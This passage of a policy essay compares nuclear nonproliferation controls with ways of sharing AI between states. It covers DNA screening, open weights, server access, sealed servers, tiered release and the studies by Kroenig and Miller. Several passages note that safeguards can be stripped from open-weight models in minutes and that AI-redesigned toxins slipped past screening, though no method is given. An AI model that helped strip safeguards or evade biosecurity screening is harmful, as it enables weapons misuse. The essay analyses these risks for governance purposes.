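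Screening does not always work even where companies carry it out. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent 38 suppliers disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 sent the DNA. The fragments were harmless by themselves, but the companies should have asked questions. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed some of them. The updated software caught about 97 percent of the redesigned toxins most likely to work. Screening will presumably need repeated updates as AI tools improve.

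Benchtop machines that make DNA are another gap, because their owners don't have to order DNA from a supplier. Few companies make these machines, and governments could require the machines to screen sequences too, but a machine in private hands is harder to supervise than a supplier.

Even perfect screening of synthetic DNA would cover only part of the danger. Some pathogens exist in nature or in laboratory freezers, so synthetic DNA is one route among several, just as reprocessing is one of two routes to a bomb. DNA screening also doesn't cover chemical weapons, for which a separate treaty restricts certain ingredients and provides for inspections.

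### Which step is closest to reprocessing

| Test | Distributing altered models | Running a large model | Ordering synthetic DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful use can do without it | Mostly | No | Yes, for most biologists |
| Dangerous use cannot | It can, by altering a model privately | True, unless a smaller model is enough | True of some biological weapons only |
| Needs a large or specialised plant | No | A server costing hundreds of thousands of dollars, but cheap to rent | Usually, though bench machines weaken this |
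| Outsiders can detect it | Public copies only | The rental, but rarely its purpose | Yes, if the supplier screens |
| Few suppliers | In practice, but easy to replace | Some very large ones and many smaller ones | Fairly few, with uneven standards |

Of the steps after fine-tuning, ordering synthetic DNA is the most similar to reprocessing. A government can restrict dangerous sequences without interfering with most biology, and suppliers can see what they are selling before they sell it. But it has not received the political effort that went into controlling reprocessing, and DNA suppliers still work under a patchwork of voluntary rules and proposals.

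The resemblance also depends on the weapon, because cyberattacks have no equivalent step. The attacker needs only a model, a computer and an internet connection, and the attack itself is also software. According to Stokel-Walker, George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November 2026 that frontier capability was now available to anyone "with no guardrails". Kurtz, whose company sells protection against such attacks, was exaggerating a little, since the best open-weight models were still some months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. But a few months gives an organisation little time to find and repair flaws in old software.

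Hacking knowledge is also harder to filter out of training data than hazardous biology, so the main obstacle left for an attacker is the target's security.

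## What the comparison implies for sharing AI between states

A supplier that cannot police fine-tuning, or most of what comes after it, can still choose what to share, and weights are only one option. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sorts the options into resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money. All three count as benefit sharing, which the report defines as any effort to speed up other countries' access to the gains from AI.

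States with leading AI companies may share AI to help poorer countries grow, but also to win customers, allies and support for their own rules on AI. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution and technology transfer with a condition familiar from nuclear trade, that dangerous capabilities should be kept from spreading. A supplier that accepts this condition has to work out how much of the benefit it can share without also passing on those capabilities.

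### Weights, servers, computing power and money

Recipients benefit most when they get a model's weights. A health ministry with a downloaded model can adapt it to a local language, keep patients' records in the country and continue using it even if relations with the supplier worsen. The supplier's only remaining control is that it can withhold its next model.

When access runs through the developer's servers, the supplier keeps the weights, so it can screen requests and cut off anyone who misuses the model. The recipient can use the most capable models without owning any AI chips, but has to keep paying and stay on good terms with the supplier. Price can also be an obstacle, since a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month in January 2025, at least a fifth of the average income in countries that the World Bank classes as low-income. Dennis and colleagues suggest subsidies or lower regional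 prices, though customers elsewhere could disguise their location to get the discount. Cheaper subscriptions would also do little for the roughly one third of the world's people who have no reliable internet access.

Computing power lets a country train or adapt its own models if it also has the data and skilled people. Many countries struggle to keep those people. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022. A supplier can deliver chips, which it cannot easily get back, or offer cloud computing, which it can reduce or withdraw. It could also check whether a cloud customer is training a large model. Neither option would stop safeguard removal, which needs only a few minutes on a few chips.

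Money is the most flexible form of sharing, since the recipient can spend it on AI or on something it needs more. It also doesn't directly transfer any dangerous ability. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would have AI companies promise in advance to give away a share of any extraordinarily large profits. But the record of foreign aid is not encouraging, as only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023. Many governments also want a say in how companies develop AI, which money doesn't give them.

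| What the supplier shares | What the recipient gains | What the supplier still controls | How dependent the recipient becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A model to run, study and adapt | Later models only | Slightly, if it has suitable machines |
| Access through servers | Use of the best models without owning chips | Weights, prices, permitted uses and continued access | Heavily |
| Cloud computing time | The means to train or adapt models | The amount, and continued access | Heavily |
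| Chips | The same means, on its own premises | Repairs and later generations | Moderately |
| Money | A free choice of what to buy | The size and timing of payments | On the donor, but not on any one model |

A supplier that can stop misuse by cutting off access to the technology itself can also cut it off for other reasons, so the supplier's control makes the recipient dependent on it.

### Returned fuel and sealed plants

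Nuclear suppliers have looked for ways to provide the benefits of their technology without leaving the dangerous part behind. One is to supply reactor fuel and take it back after use, as President Ford's advisers proposed in 1976. Russia and Iran agreed to do this in 2005 for Iran's Bushehr power station. Iran would get electricity, and the plutonium would leave the country inside the spent fuel. Iran would also need new fuel every year or two, which would give Russia continuing influence.

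Fuel return has no equivalent for downloaded weights, because the recipient can keep a copy. Server access comes closest, but it is stricter than fuel return because the recipient never holds the weights. A country with a power reactor holds the plutonium in its fuel for years, while the fuel is in use and then cooling.

A "black box" plant puts sensitive equipment in the recipient's country without giving the recipient access to it. According to press reports summarised by the Arms Control Association, the United States might build such a plant to enrich uranium in Saudi Arabia and run it while keeping Saudi staff away from the centrifuges. The United States has never supplied enrichment or reprocessing technology, even in a black box, to a country without nuclear weapons.

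The association doubts that such a plant would stay sealed. Information could leak during the joint study that comes first, or when the Saudi regulator asks how the plant works. Saudi Arabia could also seize the plant if relations broke down, and a war could endanger it. The arrangement may also be temporary. The Wall Street Journal reported that if the study does not support an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia could develop its own enrichment after ten years, or find another supplier.

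The AI equivalent would be a sealed server that runs a closed model inside the recipient's country. Confidential records would stay in the country, and the supplier would keep the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes processors with protected areas that hide a program even from the machine's owner. When the paper came out in April 2026, most of this protection worked only on ordinary processors. In the tests it cites, these ran models at about a twelfth of the speed of AI chips, so sealed servers were practical only for fairly small models.

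A leak from a sealed server would probably be worse than a leak from a sealed enrichment plant. A thief could use copied model weights immediately, but would have to build and run centrifuges to use a stolen design. However, a supplier could encrypt the weights and design the server to erase the key if anyone opened it. A government that seized the building would then have the chips but not the model.

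### Why recipients resent the terms

Terms of this kind have angered governments that had no plans for a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty guarantees its members the right to peaceful nuclear technology, which several of them take to include enrichment and reprocessing. When a supplier refuses to sell such plants to a country that has kept its promises, that country's government can feel it is getting less than the treaty offered. Exceptions make this worse, as when South Korea had to ask for permission that Japan and India already had.

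In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that the main nuclear suppliers stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to any state that did not already have it, which would have made the existing division permanent. The suppliers never reached consensus on the proposal, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), and the Obama administration instead tried to attach conditions to some of its own agreements.

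Dennis and colleagues expect similar resentment over AI. If a country came to rely on a foreign model to run its public services, the supplier could threaten to withdraw the model unless the country changed an unrelated policy. A supplier could also restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then present easing the restriction as a benefit. Countries that fear this have had little influence over the rules so far. A United Nations report found that the G7 countries had joined all seven of the major international non-UN initiatives on AI governance that it examined, while 118 countries had joined none.

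Giving recipients a share of the control would help. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes that regional bodies such as the African Union check compliance, and that no single government or company be able to disable another country's chips. This would protect recipients from arbitrary decisions, but it would also delay justified action against a country that was misusing the technology, because several parties would have to agree first.

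### The dispute over nuclear assistance

How much a supplier should withhold depends on which kinds of help have led to weapons. Political scientists who have studied this statistically for nuclear technology disagree.

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that peaceful nuclear cooperation, even training scientists or providing research and power reactors, made a state more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. Fuhrmann's companion study of why suppliers help, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, used data on more than 2,000 agreements between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. If peaceful help makes weapons more likely, withholding only reprocessing is not enough. The equivalent worry for AI is that a country that learns to run and adapt harmless models also gains people who could make dangerous ones.

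In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) studied a narrower kind of help, counting assistance as sensitive only if it included weapon designs, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help with building an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Supplying power reactors did not count. Twelve states received sensitive assistance between 1945 and 2000. Nine states acquired nuclear weapons in the same period, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received such help.

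The main analysis covered 156 countries and used a Cox proportional-hazards model, which estimates the rate at which states that do not yet have nuclear weapons acquire them:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx + other factors)

Here h₀(t) is the underlying rate at time *t*, and *x* is 1 for a state that has ever received sensitive assistance and 0 for any other. The other factors include wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances. Kroenig estimated β at 2.093, and e^2.093 is about 8.1, so recipients acquired weapons at roughly eight times the rate of otherwise similar states, an increase of 711 percent. When Kroenig compared recipients only with the states most like them, the increase was more than 1,200 percent.

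These large estimates are imprecise because they rest on so few cases. The standard error on β is 0.641, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 to 28 times the rate. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a state that asks for a reprocessing plant may already want a bomb, and its supplier may want it to have one. The Soviet Union helped China partly to strengthen it against the United States. Kroenig partly addressed this problem by looking only at the 18 countries that had weapons programmes. Among them, sensitive assistance still raised the rate by 338 percent.

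Five of the twelve recipients in Kroenig's study (Japan, Taiwan, Iraq, Egypt and Algeria) got help with reprocessing but no other sensitive technology, and none of them has acquired nuclear weapons. China, Israel and Pakistan, which did acquire them, each received enrichment technology or a weapon design as well as help with reprocessing. Five cases cannot show that help with reprocessing is harmless, especially as American pressure stopped or limited some of it. But the study supports withholding the whole set of sensitive technologies more clearly than it supports withholding reprocessing alone.

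Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, challenged the broader worry about peaceful nuclear power. Miller counted only countries with power reactors operating or under construction, whereas Fuhrmann counted agreements. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Both findings can be true if the research and training that such agreements cover matter more than the power stations.

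Miller's data had one entry for each country in each year from 1954 to 2000, about 6,200 in total. The annual chance of starting a weapons programme was 0.17 percent for countries with a working power reactor and 0.25 percent for the rest. When reactors under construction were also counted, the order reversed, with 0.51 percent for countries with a reactor and 0.20 percent for those without. These last two percentages are based on only four new weapons programmes in countries with reactors and eleven in countries without.

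Miller then used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an event. After allowing for wealth and industry, the odds of starting a weapons programme were 1.4 times as high in countries with a reactor in operation or under construction, but this was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The odds were about seven times as high in countries with an industrial base. None of Miller's nine main versions of the analysis showed a significant link between nuclear power and the pursuit of weapons. With fifteen events, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect, as Miller partly acknowledges. Among states that pursued weapons, four of the nine with energy programmes succeeded, compared with three of the eight without.

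Miller argues that politics offsets the technical advantage reactors give a state seeking a bomb. A nuclear power programme attracts scrutiny from inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, and it makes sanctions more damaging because most programmes depend on imported fuel and equipment. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

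Together, Kroenig's and Miller's findings support the traditional policy of selling reactors but withholding the sensitive plants. For AI, Miller's explanation matters more than the statistics. If reactors have been fairly safe to share because inspectors keep visiting and suppliers keep delivering fuel, the result does not apply to downloaded weights, which need no resupply and come with no inspections. It applies better to server access, where the provider can see how customers use the model and can cut off their access.

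### The case for open weights

Server access suits the supplier well, so recipients have reason to be wary of it. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, whose author advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues for independence. Only 30 countries host public cloud centres with the chips that AI needs. Together, the United States and China have nearly as many of these centres as the rest of the world combined, and the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance. Most countries cannot train a leading model, but many can download one and adapt a smaller version to run on machines they already own.

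Open weights also help research. Much of what outsiders know about how refusals fail comes from experiments on models they could download and alter, and a developer that controls access can refuse to allow such experiments. Some developers release weights partly because they believe public scrutiny finds safety problems that their own testing misses. Open models also create competition, so a government that could run one has more bargaining power with a company selling server access. There is less evidence about the economic benefits. *Beyond the Binary* reports nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on GitHub in 2024, almost double the number a year earlier, but notes that few studies measure what open-weight models contribute.

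*The Open-Weight Paradox* also argues that restrictions can push people towards tools that nobody supervises. It cites a survey in which 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that their staff were using prohibited public AI tools, and the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of advanced chips. Employees who use a banned chatbot are breaking an office rule, often on a service that its provider can monitor, and the smuggling shows that people want chips. Both are indirect evidence, and neither shows that withholding the weights of a dangerous model would make its misuse more likely. The paper's claim is more modest, since it accepts that limits on access can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities.

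The paper's alternative is to allow open weights and put the controls into the chips. Chips would keep a signed record of any training run above a set size, restrict the most capable models to approved machines, and lose some functions if they failed to check in regularly. Older chips without these features would stay in use for years, and the threshold for recording would have to be extremely low to catch safeguard removal. A country whose chips need regular approval from outside would again depend on others, much as it would on a fuel supplier. By the paper's own account, fear of a remote off-switch could discourage even allies from buying such chips.

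### Release in tiers

*Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes matching a model's openness to its demonstrated safety. Most models could remain open. If a model crossed a danger threshold but was valuable to science, its developer could let approved researchers download it, as the UK Biobank does with medical data. Other researchers could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without receiving its weights. *Beyond the Binary* accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release.

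Access tiers make sense because the danger varies between models. If a developer had thoroughly filtered hazardous biology out of a model's training data, it could perhaps release the model openly, even if the model was very good at other kinds of science. A model with advanced hacking skills would need a more restricted tier, because nobody has found a good way to remove them.

The approved download is the weakest part of the scheme. A researcher with excellent credentials can still be careless or have a computer stolen, and a single leaked copy is enough to defeat the scheme. A sandbox avoids this but prevents some kinds of research. Sharing between countries also raises the question of who approves the researchers. If an American company decided which Kenyan virologists could be trusted, the tiers would cause the same resentment as nuclear consent rights. Common standards from an international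 network of AI safety institutes, which the report recommends, would be easier to accept.

Tiers also bind only the developers who adopt them. *Beyond the Binary* gives an example from 2025, when Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By July, DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher overall than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but no common standard required anyone to check before release.

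### What a delay of a few months buys

One supplier's restraint helps only until somebody else releases a comparable model. *Beyond the Binary* reports that in 2024 Epoch AI found open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the most advanced closed ones, depending on the task. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 were about four months in general ability and six to seven months in cybersecurity.

Six months can be useful in cybersecurity if software companies get the closed model first and use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. It is much less useful against biological weapons, because defences such as new laws, laboratory controls and stocks of medicine usually take longer to prepare.

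These delays are about as long as the four to six months that Oak Ridge estimated for building a quick reprocessing plant. The nuclear delay begins when a particular state starts to break the rules, and other governments can use the time to stop it. The AI delay, however, ends for everyone at once when a developer lawfully publishes a new model, so there is no offender for governments to put pressure on.

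Governments could lengthen the delay by restricting open releases, but the effect would depend on which governments did so. An American ban on open weights would not stop Chinese developers from publishing theirs. In 2025 *Beyond the Binary* named DeepSeek and Alibaba as major Chinese companies that mainly released their models openly, and strong open-weight models since then, such as Kimi K3, have also been Chinese. A Chinese ban would not bind American developers or France's Mistral. A much longer delay would therefore need an agreement between the United States and China, and probably others, while they are competing for customers. The nuclear suppliers had been meeting for almost thirty years when they could not agree on Bush's proposal in 2004.

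The short lag also limits what a supplier can demand in return for server access. For most work, such as summarising clinical notes, a model that is a few months behind is good enough. A government that dislikes the terms can use the open model instead and lose little. Dennis and colleagues similarly warn that benefit sharing may be redundant if AI spreads quickly through the market. Strict conditions will mostly affect countries that need the best models or lack the machines to run a large open one.

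### What a failed comparison can teach

Hatz argues that a nuclear comparison can be useful even where it fails. Stated so generally, this would make every comparison worthwhile, because each would teach something whether or not it fits. A stricter test is whether the failure reveals something that would change a decision and that people would probably have missed by studying AI alone.

Much of what is wrong with comparing fine-tuning to reprocessing could be learned without the comparison. Machine-learning researchers didn't need nuclear history to measure how cheaply they could remove a model's refusals, and everybody knows that files are easy to copy. The comparison could even have misled people by encouraging them to look for an AI equivalent of the reprocessing plant, when a laptop can be enough to remove the safeguards.

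Hatz's argument is stronger on the supplier's position after delivery. In the nuclear case, the recipient's independence and the supplier's loss of control were closely connected, whereas debates about open weights tend to treat the first purely as a benefit and the second purely as a risk. If Miller is right, recipients' need for fuel, parts and good relations helped make reactors reasonably safe to sell, and it was also what many recipients disliked most. Anyone negotiating an agreement to share AI could therefore ask what the other country will still need from the supplier a year later. With server access or cloud computing, it will need continued service. With weights, it will need at most the next model, and another developer may release that first.
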